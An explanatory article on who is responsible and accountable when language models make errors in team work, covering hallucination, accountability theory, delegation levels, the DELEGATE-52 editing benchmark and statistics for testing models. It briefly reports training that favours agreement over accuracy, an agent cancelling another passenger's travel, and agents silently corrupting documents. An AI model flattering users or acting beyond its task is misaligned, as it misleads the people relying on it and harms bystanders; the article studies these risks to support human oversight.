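# Responsibility and accountability when language models make errors in team work

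## How a language model's errors travel through a team

Consultancies, law firms, hospitals, software companies and laboratories now use language models for tasks such as drafting reports, searching sources, writing code and analysing data. Some of the output is wrong, and some of those errors reach a client, a court or a patient under a person's name. These teams have to catch errors before the work leaves the team. They also have to decide in advance who will explain the errors they miss and who will pay for any damage they cause.

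### Why models and agents produce false statements

A language model is a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of development. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer and answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics or code. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a file store or an email account. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to plan and book a holiday. The agent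 splits the goal into steps, searches for somewhere to stay and buys the flights.

Models and agents can produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts with pretraining. Any model that generates statements can also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, and Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. Sorting is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but hard for birthdays because they follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays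 wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes. By the same reasoning, a model is more likely to be wrong about the founding date of a minor supplier than about the capital of France.

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers optimise for discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, for instance, guessing would raise a model's average score only when it was more than 50% confident. Their analysis also covers models that search for sources, because a model whose search finds nothing must still choose between guessing and admitting ignorance.

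*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is that human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their approval can favour agreement over accuracy. The other is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on every possible input. However, the proof gives no error rate for any particular job, and it defines hallucination so broadly that an honest "I don't know" would seem to count. Supplying the right documents helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models were asked whether a statement followed from a text, and their answers depended partly on whether the statement had appeared in their training data.

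The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence up to December 2025, judged that hallucinations had become less likely but that systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks. People have fewer chances to step in when they use agents, because an agent can act before anyone has read its output. When several agents share a job, one can also build on another's error, although there was still little evidence of this from systems in real use.

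### A team that issues 40 reports a month

A hypothetical team issues 40 client reports a month. Each report contains 50 checkable claims, such as dates, sums or quotations that someone could compare with a source, for a total of 2,000 claims a month. A language model drafts each report, an analyst reviews the draft, and a partner signs the final version. In one draft, for a client who is thinking of buying a parts manufacturer, the model gives 2031 instead of 2028 as the year the manufacturer's largest supply contract ends.

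The sentence about 2031 is a silent error, meaning a wrong output that gives no sign of being wrong. A junior colleague who was unsure of the date might have left a gap or a query in the margin, but a model's wrong sentences often read just like its right ones. The Law Commission describes the same problem in court documents, where lawyers have relied on nonexistent cases that had plausible names, citations and even quotations.

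### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who was responsible for the wrong date?" has several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four of them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

| Sense | Meaning | In the contract example | Can a model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task responsibility | Having a piece of work to do | The model had to draft, the analyst to review, the partner to approve | Yes |
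| Causal responsibility | Being one of the causes of a result | The model's output, the analyst's oversight and the partner's signature | Yes |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame or praise | Perhaps the analyst who skipped a check, or the partner who left no time for it | No |
| Legal liability | Owing compensation or facing a penalty | Perhaps the firm, under its contract with the client | No |

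Porter and colleagues use the wider term "role-responsibility", which covers moral and legal duties as well as tasks, and conclude that AI systems "can only have tasks". They argue that a model cannot be blamed because it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers point instead to a lack of consciousness or understanding. The legal position does not depend on which explanation is right, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on English private law starts from the premise that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so liability has to fall on someone else.

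A person who causes a harm does not always deserve blame for it. If the client had supplied a contract with a misprinted date, an analyst who carefully checked the draft against that contract would have helped cause the error but would not deserve blame. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both blame and liability, but the law makes exceptions. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, most often when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Philosophers also dispute whether AI creates responsibility gaps, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

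### Accountability needs someone who can ask

Accountability is narrower than responsibility. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where the forum might be a parliament, a court or an audit office. For the partner who signs client reports, the forums include the client, a professional body and, if things go badly, a court. Within the team, the partner is the forum for the analyst.

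Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would limit it to reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He deliberately chose the broader word "consequences" over "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and some forums reward good conduct.

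A language model fails this test in more than one way. It will generate an explanation of the 2031 date on request, but the Law Commission warns that a model's answers about how it arrived at an output are not necessarily reliable. The model has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. When developers penalise wrong outputs during post-training, they adjust the model's future output. This resembles a sanction, but it gives the client who relied on the wrong date neither an answer nor compensation, and the team that uses the model usually has no say in it.

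So the accountable party has to be a person or an organisation. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands": when several people have worked on something, outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. A client can turn to the firm as a whole, but the firm still has to determine who is accountable internally. A team therefore needs a named owner for each step or product, the one person accountable for it. In the example, the analyst owns the review and the partner owns the report.

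### Five stages of an error

The psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a complex system to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that every slice has holes that open and close at random, and that harm follows when the holes line up. The wrong contract date passes through five stages on its way to the client and back.

The model introduces the error when it writes 2031. The team could have prevented this by keeping contract terms out of the model's task, giving it the contract, or telling it to leave a blank where the documents don't give the answer. Testing these measures on past reports would have shown how well they work.

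Next, the analyst misses the wrong date. Opening the contract at the right page would catch it, and a program that compares the dates in a draft with those in the source files might catch it too. A check's detection rate is the share of existing errors it finds. Reading for style and plausibility can catch a clumsy sentence but is unlikely to catch a plausible wrong date.

The partner then releases the report by signing it, and the date becomes an escaped error, one that has passed every check and left the team. A partner who refuses to sign until the analyst has shown a source for each important claim might still catch it. This check depends on the delegation level, which is how much the model may do unattended, from suggesting to acting without approval. If an agent has permission to email finished reports to clients, they go out without the partner's signature.

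A released error does not always cause harm. A wrong date in an appendix has no effect if nobody reads it. The harm occurs when the client relies on the date and makes an offer that counts on three more years of income from the contract. Before then, the client's lawyers may notice the error, or a correction from the team may arrive.

Finally, once prevention has failed, someone has to answer for the error. The remaining danger is that nobody does, or that the wrong person does. *What's my role?* lists three ways in which responsibility for a role can fail: nobody assigned it, two parties had it, or nobody communicated it. The analyst may have believed that the partner checked dates, while the partner believed the same of the analyst. Named owners and a record of who checked what guard against these failures. They also affect how people work before an error occurs because, as Bovens observes,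 people who expect questions adjust their conduct in advance.

Some invented figures show how the checks combine. Suppose that 2% of the model's claims are wrong, that the analyst finds 75% of the wrong ones, and that the partner, reading faster, finds 20% of those still left:

2,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.20) = 8

Forty wrong claims enter the drafts each month, and eight get past both the analyst and the partner. That is 0.4% of all claims, but if the eight are spread at random, about seven of the 40 reports will contain at least one. The partner's 20% must apply to the errors the analyst missed, which are probably harder to catch. If neither of them opens the contract, both miss the wrong date for the same reason, so their misses coincide more often than chance would predict.

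### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In these figures, the analyst catches most of the errors that get caught. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt how well anyone can do such a job. Drawing on process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge observed that designers automated whatever they could and left the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. The main ones were watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed, and automation made both harder.

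People get worse at taking over from an automated system because skills fade without practice and rarely used knowledge is hard to recall. Yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, a recruit who has only reviewed a model's drafts may lack knowledge that an analyst has gained from writing hundreds of reports, such as where to look for easily missed end dates in contracts.

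People find it hard to monitor a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A tick-box checklist beside a draft carries the same risk. The team wants its analyst to accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. But a long run of correct drafts makes the analyst more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite evidence against it.

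A better model can therefore reduce the errors that get through review by less than it reduces the errors in drafts. Suppose the model's error rate falls tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, so that only four wrong claims a month enter the drafts. The analyst now meets an error in only one report out of ten, and finds 25% of them instead of 75%. If the partner still finds 20% of the rest, between two and three errors a month get past both of them, compared with eight before, a reduction by a factor of about three.

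In discussing remedies, Bainbridge says that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. A language model's silent errors do not meet this standard. Bainbridge also warns against raising the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system. Teams come close to doing this when they use seeded errors, which they plant to measure whether a check finds them. They can meet part of the objection by telling reviewers that the team plants some errors itself.

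Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It also concerns plant operators, who may have seconds to act, whereas an office analyst has time to stop and read the contract. The points about skill and attention still apply in an office, and the effort of checking may matter more there. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. If an analyst needs six minutes to trace a claim to its source, checking all 50 claims in a report takes five hours, and checking a month's 40 reports takes 200 hours.

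## Choosing which tasks to give to a language model

Tracing every claim in 40 reports to its source takes 200 hours a month, so the team needs to know where a model's help is worth that effort. A single report involves many tasks, from formatting tables to judging whether a supplier will renew a contract, and the answer differs between them. Before giving a task to a model, the team should compare the effort of checking the result with the effort of doing the work. It should also consider how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, how many steps the model will take unattended, and whether anyone on the team can judge the result.

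### Five questions about a task

A model saves time only if instructing it, checking its output and correcting its errors take less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose the analyst needs 12 hours to write a report alone. With a model's draft, the analyst spends half an hour on instructions, five hours tracing the 50 claims and an hour on corrections, which saves five and a half hours. A summary of 300 pages of contracts is a worse candidate, because the analyst has to read the contracts to find out whether the summary omits an important clause, and reading them is most of the work of writing the summary.

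The possible damage determines how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose one contract date in 1,000 is still wrong after the ordinary review, and a wrong date costs the client £200,000. Checking each date against the contract takes six minutes, costs about £10 of the analyst's time, and removes three-quarters of the remaining errors. Each check therefore prevents an average loss of £150 (0.00075 × £200,000). If the item were a page number and an error cost £50 to correct, the same check would prevent an average loss of about 4p.

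A team often cannot undo an error once it has reached someone outside the team. The analyst can correct a wrong date in a draft within minutes, but nobody can recall an email that the client has read. Some actions also affect people who never agreed to the arrangement. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

Agents now take many steps between human checks, and few reviewers would read a hundred intermediate outputs. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 long knowledge-work tasks and counted an average of 76 to 103 turns per task at its three highest effort settings. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, averaged 55.

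Failures can also go unnoticed when one agent passes work to another. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compares a single agent that searches the web itself with an agent that passes the searching to a second one. On questions where a website refused access to a page, the single agent still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% when the first agent had to delegate and 52% when delegation was optional. The agent that writes the final answer receives only the second agent's reply, with no record of the blocked page, which may explain part of the gap. In the client team, a second agent that failed to open a supply contract might take the end date from an old press release, and the draft would look complete.

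Finally, a team should give a language model a task only if someone can tell whether the work is good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that called for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model, and only a reviewer who could open the 3D file would have noticed the defect. A consultancy faces the same problem if a language model builds a valuation spreadsheet that neither the analyst nor the partner can follow, so it should find someone who can or do the task itself.

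### Four delegation levels

The answers to these questions suggest how far the model may go unattended.

| Delegation level | What the model may do | What a person does | Task in the client team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Offer options, questions or arguments | Does the work and decides | Listing reasons why the supplier might not renew |
| Draft for review | Produce the work | Checks it before anyone relies on it | Writing the report from contracts and accounts |
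| Act after approval | Prepare an action and carry it out once approved | Approves each action | Emailing the client to ask for a missing contract |
| Act with later review | Act immediately | Inspects the results afterwards | Renaming and sorting files within one client's folder |

Renaming files suits the last level because a mistake does little damage and the analyst can reverse it in seconds, provided the system keeps the old names. Moving files between clients would be riskier, because a confidential document in the wrong client's folder is a breach as soon as someone opens it.

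The report belongs at "draft for review". Its errors can be expensive, but the analyst can check each claim against a source before the draft leaves the firm. The email to the client cannot be undone once sent, but it is short enough for the analyst to read in full before approving it. That approval has to cover the final text, the attachments and the recipients. If the analyst approves only a plan to "contact the client about missing documents", the agent is in effect acting with later review.

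Deciding whether to renew stays at "suggest" because no document contains the answer. The partner may know that the supplier's new owner wants to leave the market, and can use the model's list to check for other relevant factors.

A team can split a large task across levels. For the contract date, the model could extract every end date along with its page number and exact wording. The analyst could then check each date in one minute instead of six, without any improvement in the model.

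Later review relies on a record of what the agent did, and having one can make a team complacent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that such records can make delegated action look legitimate while the burden of proving and repairing an error falls on people who are least able to inspect the system. For example, a client whose file has gone missing cannot read the consultancy's logs. So before letting an agent act with later review, the team should check that its own members can find and repair likely errors without waiting for a complaint.

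### How DELEGATE-52 tests long editing jobs

The best direct evidence on handing over a long series of edits comes from Microsoft Research. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (April 2026) introduced a test called DELEGATE-52 and ran 19 models on it. The test has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

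Testing a model on a long editing job normally requires an expert to write the correct version of the document after every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. One of their test environments contains a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger. The model first splits the ledger into files by type of expense, and then, in a new session with no memory of the first, merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. These two interactions make one round trip, and the main experiment chains ten of them, or 20 interactions in total.

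The original documents are real and contain about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need, as it might in an office. For each domain, a program compares the content of the final document with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

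A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps, and found that models had fully or partly attempted the edit in 93.8% of them. The score still measures only how well a document is preserved, so a poor edit that is easy to reverse can score well.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions (%) | Score after 20 interactions (%) | Runs with a critical failure by then (%) |
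|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing about half the content on average by the end. Even the three best lost about 25% on average. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it. Models generally did better with code and highly structured formats than with ordinary prose. Earnings statements, which a consultancy handles often, were among the weaker domains.

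Most of the damage came suddenly, although the averages make it look gradual. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least ten points in one round trip, and these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content. Stronger models more often altered it, which is harder to notice because a table with changed figures leaves no gap.

The damage was worse in longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Removing unneeded material raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, while extending the chain to 100 interactions brought it below 60%. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes. The client team can therefore give the model one chapter at a time, leave out files it doesn't need and ask for specific changes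 instead of a rewrite.

### Tools, checks and the limits of the test

In tests by Laban and colleagues, four GPT models did worse with tools than without them. The models could read and write files and run code through a basic harness, the software that connects a model to files, tools and checks. They lost an average of six more points with the harness, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models had to process two to five times as much input, and they often rewrote files directly instead of running code, which could alter one line without reproducing the rest. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10%.

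Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says its harness does not represent systems built for a particular business. No one corrected the documents during the test, so damage from one round trip carried into the next. An analyst who compared a ledger with the original after each edit could have stopped some of the damage.

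Two studies from later in 2026 suggest how much the software around a model can matter. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* tests agents on converting legislation into a structured file format. Scores varied most when a single agent kept all its intermediate work in one long session. The very low scores disappeared when several agents explicitly passed that work on and stored it so that a failed step could resume. In *Lost in Delegation*, by contrast, the second agent returned only its final response. Dividing a job among agents may therefore help or hurt, depending on what they pass on.

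*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a writing system that lets a model change only a few lines at a time and keeps a change only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. Readers compared 16 pairs of documents and preferred the version with small patches every time when the facts had to stay fixed. But in a larger run of 192 jobs with short articles and one model, about 15% of the accepted patches failed a strict test of whether they had fixed the fault. Small patches protect the rest of the report, but the analyst still has to read the changed sentence.

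DELEGATE-52 also covers only older models. Its newest GPT model dates from March 2026, before systems such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so newer models may well do better, but these results do not show how much of the remaining loss they avoid or in which domains.

### Why multiplying the losses gives the wrong answer

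It is tempting to estimate a long job from a short trial. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. If it kept 94.3% of the remaining content in each of ten round trips, it would end with:

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

If every document lost 5.7% of its remaining score in each round trip, the average after ten would be about 56%, but the measured score was 71.5%. Some documents are much more fragile than others, which an average doesn't show. If half of them never lost anything and the other half lost 11.4% in each round trip, the average after one would still be 94.3%. After ten, the first half would score 100% and the second half about 30%, for an average of 65%.

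The critical failures fit this explanation. They occurred in 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs in the first round trip. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, about 78% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 55.2% did. Repetition may also have slowed the losses. Most environments had fewer than ten edits, so the researchers reused edits, and a repeated edit has less undamaged content left to harm.

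Multiplication overstated the loss for all 19 models, but by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly equal scores after two interactions, yet the prediction was about 7 points too low for GPT 5 and about 25 points too low for Kimi K2.5. No fixed correction would have made the predictions accurate for both, so a team that plans to let a model make 20 edits has to test it over 20 edits.

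Multiplication also doesn't give a safe worst-case estimate for other work. Laban and colleagues designed their edits to be independent of each other, but the steps in a client report may depend on earlier ones. A wrong contract date could affect a revenue forecast, then a valuation, then the advice to buy, even if the model carried out each of those later steps correctly.

### What models do well on professional tasks

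DELEGATE-52 measures whether documents stay intact through repeated editing. Other tests measure whether finished work is good enough, and models have improved quickly on these. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators decide whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When the test came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% in testing by the Center for AI Safety.

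The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and architecture work, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models write client reports. But its results do undermine the common rule of giving models short tasks. The rule has some basis in software work. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that the length of task a model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months, while the length it could complete 80% of the time was roughly a quarter as long. On the index, however, success did not fall as the time a human needed rose. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some that would take a person hours.

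OpenAI's GDPval is closer to office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a document or a spreadsheet. At its launch in 2025, professionals compared the models' work with human work without knowing which was which. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did best, equalling or beating the human on 47.6% of 220 sampled tasks.

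Artificial Analysis has since adapted GDPval to compare models with each other. In September 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.1 an Elo rating of 1,853 and Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1,824 on the second version. On the usual Elo scale, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. The ratings show which model tends to win, but not whether either model's work would satisfy a client. The judge may also be a model. Gemini 3 Pro judged the first version, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

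Tests with fixed criteria are easier to apply to the client team. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows. On GDP.pdf, which requires reasoning over professional documents, the model met every criterion in 31% of attempts, the best result at the time. An attempt that misses one criterion may still make a useful draft, but a team that let the model send its work straight to clients would need every important criterion met.

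In a 2025 preprint that Margondai and colleagues discuss, Nori and colleagues tested a Microsoft medical diagnosis system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of them correctly, depending on the set-up, while 21 physicians averaged 20%.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists facing unusually difficult cases, and the study barred them from using the search engines and colleagues they would consult in practice. Microsoft-affiliated researchers were also evaluating Microsoft's own system. The preprint is good evidence that a model can help with a difficult, well-documented case, but it doesn't show how the system would compare with physicians who have their usual resources, or how it would compare on ordinary cases.

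The result also leaves open how a hospital should delegate the work. A wrong diagnosis of a published case harms nobody, but a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. A hospital might therefore let the system suggest a diagnosis while a physician decides whether to start a risky treatment. Whether the physician's involvement improves the outcome would need to be tested separately.

Tests of office work also simplify it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three such tests, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Client requests often are not, so someone may have to find out that the client cares about the supply contract before anyone can ask a model when the contract ends.

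### Keeping the choices up to date

Any list of suitable tasks will soon be out of date. A team that ruled out a task in late 2025 because the best agents failed at it might find a year later that the best agents succeed. If nobody revisited the rule, the analyst would waste time on work an agent could do.

The five questions will stay useful longer than the answers to them. A better model makes fewer errors and may need fewer checks, but the team still cannot take back an email the client has read, and a wrong date in an acquisition still costs as much. The team can therefore record, beside each task, its delegation level, the model and harness in use, and the reason for the decision. A reason such as "the model gets dates wrong" could stop being true with the next release, while "nobody here can check the valuation" will remain true until the firm trains or hires someone who can.

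New models do not improve at everything, so the team should also be ready to lower a level. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most tests but dropped about 45 points on the adapted GDPval. Artificial Analysis also has a test of long projects, which it grades for task success and quality of presentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, scored 1,811 on that test, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 1,781.

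When a team switches to a new model, a check that helped the old one can make results worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests a component called Jev that reviews an agent's work and can send it back. On spreadsheet tasks, Jev raised the success rate of the small model GPT-5.4 mini from 60% to 66%, but with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate fell from 88% to 81%. In one case, Jev rejected a spreadsheet because some cells were blank, although the task required them to be.

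The team therefore has reason to reconsider the decision when the model, harness or type of document changes. If a new model seems better at extracting contract dates, the analyst can test it on old contracts whose end dates the team has already confirmed, while the live reports stay at "draft for review".

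## Testing a model on the team's own work

Old contracts with confirmed end dates are an easy first test. Testing a model on whole reports takes more preparation, including deciding what counts as a pass before seeing the results. Otherwise, the team can easily excuse the errors it finds.

### From past reports to a delegation level

The analyst first draws past reports at random, so that the test doesn't consist only of memorable ones. Each test item contains the client's request, the source files as they stood at the time, and a list of claims with their correct answers. The analyst has to remove the finished report from the folder, or an agent could copy from it. The report may also contain escaped errors, so someone has to trace each answer back to its source rather than rely on the report as an answer key.

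The United States audits its food-aid payments in a similar way. As Chohlas-Wood (2026) describes in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, states draw a random sample of households every month. Auditors then re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. This can reveal errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never disclosed. The client team would face the same problem if a supplier extended a contract by letter and nobody filed the letter. For each wrong payment, the auditors also record which part of the case was wrong and what caused the error.

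The client team needs similar categories, ranked by the harm each kind of error could do. It might choose these:

| Error type | Example | Severity | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact that affects the client's decision | Contract end date, annual revenue | Severe | None in 300 claims |
| Missing fact that affects the decision | A clause that lets the supplier leave early | Severe | None in 20 contracts with such a clause |
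| Right fact, wrong source | Correct date, wrong page number | Moderate | At most 2% of claims |
| Poor wording | A clumsy or repetitive sentence | Minor | No limit, but the analyst records the editing time |

Before anyone runs the model, an analyst who has not seen the reports should do the same items by hand. If the analyst gets three of 150 claims wrong, the team has no reason to reject the model for getting three wrong, unless its errors are more severe. The comparison can also expose mistakes in the answer key, which may be at fault when the analyst and the model independently give the same "wrong" answer.

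Once the team has the human results, it writes down its pass marks. The food-aid audits have fixed limits too. In the 2024 fiscal year, a wrong payment counted as an error only if it was off by more than $56. From October 2027, a state whose errors reach 6% of the money it pays out will have to pay for part of the benefits.

If the model passes the test on old files, the team runs it alongside live work. The analyst writes each report without seeing the model's draft, then compares the two. An agent that would normally send emails saves them in a folder instead. Live work brings problems that tidy old files may lack, such as a missing page or a client who changes the question halfway through.

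The team chooses a delegation level only after this testing, and only for the task it tested. A model that extracts contract dates well may still write poorly to clients. The test covers only the model, so the team has to measure separately how well the analyst catches the errors that remain.

### What 150 correct claims prove

Suppose the model gets all of 150 claims right. If its true error rate were 2% and the claims were independent, the chance of such a perfect score would be:

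0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a model that gets one claim in 50 wrong would still get through a 150-claim test without an error about once in 20 attempts. By the rule of three, if a test finds no errors in n independent items, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For the client team, the limit is 3/150, or 2%. At that rate, 40 of the 2,000 claims in its drafts each month would be wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.2% would take a test of 1,500 claims with no errors.

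Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has experienced. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller with 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the rule as an approximation for samples of more than 30, and also advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm. A team that only skims the drafts when grading its test may find no errors because it missed them.

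The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 30 of the 150 claims are contract dates and the team finds no errors, the error rate on dates could still be as high as 10%. A team that wants more certainty can use a higher confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general formula for this. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the limit for 150 claims with no errors rises to about 3%.

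A pass mark of zero severe errors can also reject good models. A model with a true severe-error rate of 0.2% would fail the test of 300 claims about 45% of the time. If the team allows one severe error, it needs about 474 claims to keep the same 1% limit, but that model would then pass about 75% of the time instead of 55%.

### Claims from the same report

The formula assumes that each claim is a separate piece of evidence, but claims from the same report usually aren't. For example, the revenue figures in a report may all be right or all be wrong, depending on whether the model opened the correct year's accounts. A test of 150 claims from three reports therefore provides much less evidence than a test of 150 claims from 150 reports.

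Survey statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per report and r is the correlation between errors in the same report. With 50 claims from each of three reports and a correlation of 0.1, the calculation is:

150 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 25

The 150 claims give about as much information as 25 independent ones, so finding no errors in them is compatible with an error rate as high as about 11%. Taking five claims from each of 30 reports instead raises the equivalent number to about 107 and lowers the limit to about 2.8%. The team won't know the real correlation in advance, but it can still check a few claims in each of many reports.

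### Severe errors too rare to sample

Suppose one claim in 5,000 reveals another client's confidential figures. At 24,000 claims a year, the team would make this error about five times a year, but a random test of 150 claims would have only a 3% chance of containing one.

Larger samples help only up to a point. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way but does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, the company relies on tests designed to provoke them.

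Past failures are a good source of test cases. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running agent and built difficult test cases from the failures it had observed. Improving the agent's results on these cases also made its behaviour safer in real use.

The client team can build its own test set from contracts that have caused trouble before, such as one with an amendment that changes the end date, one with a missing page, or two from suppliers with similar names. Some questions should have no answer in the files, so the right response is a blank. To test for leaks, the analyst can put an invented figure from a fictitious client in a nearby folder and check whether it appears in the draft. The error rate on these cases is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary work, because the team chose them for being hard, but each failure shows which tasks need a stricter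 check or a lower delegation level.

### Answer keys and word overlap

A vague answer key can make a model look better or worse than it is. If a contract ends in 2027 but renews automatically for two years unless someone gives notice, "2027" and "2029" are both defensible answers to "When does the contract end?" The key should state which date is correct, what else the answer must mention and which mistakes count as severe. Two people can find most of the ambiguities by grading the same ten answers separately and discussing every difference.

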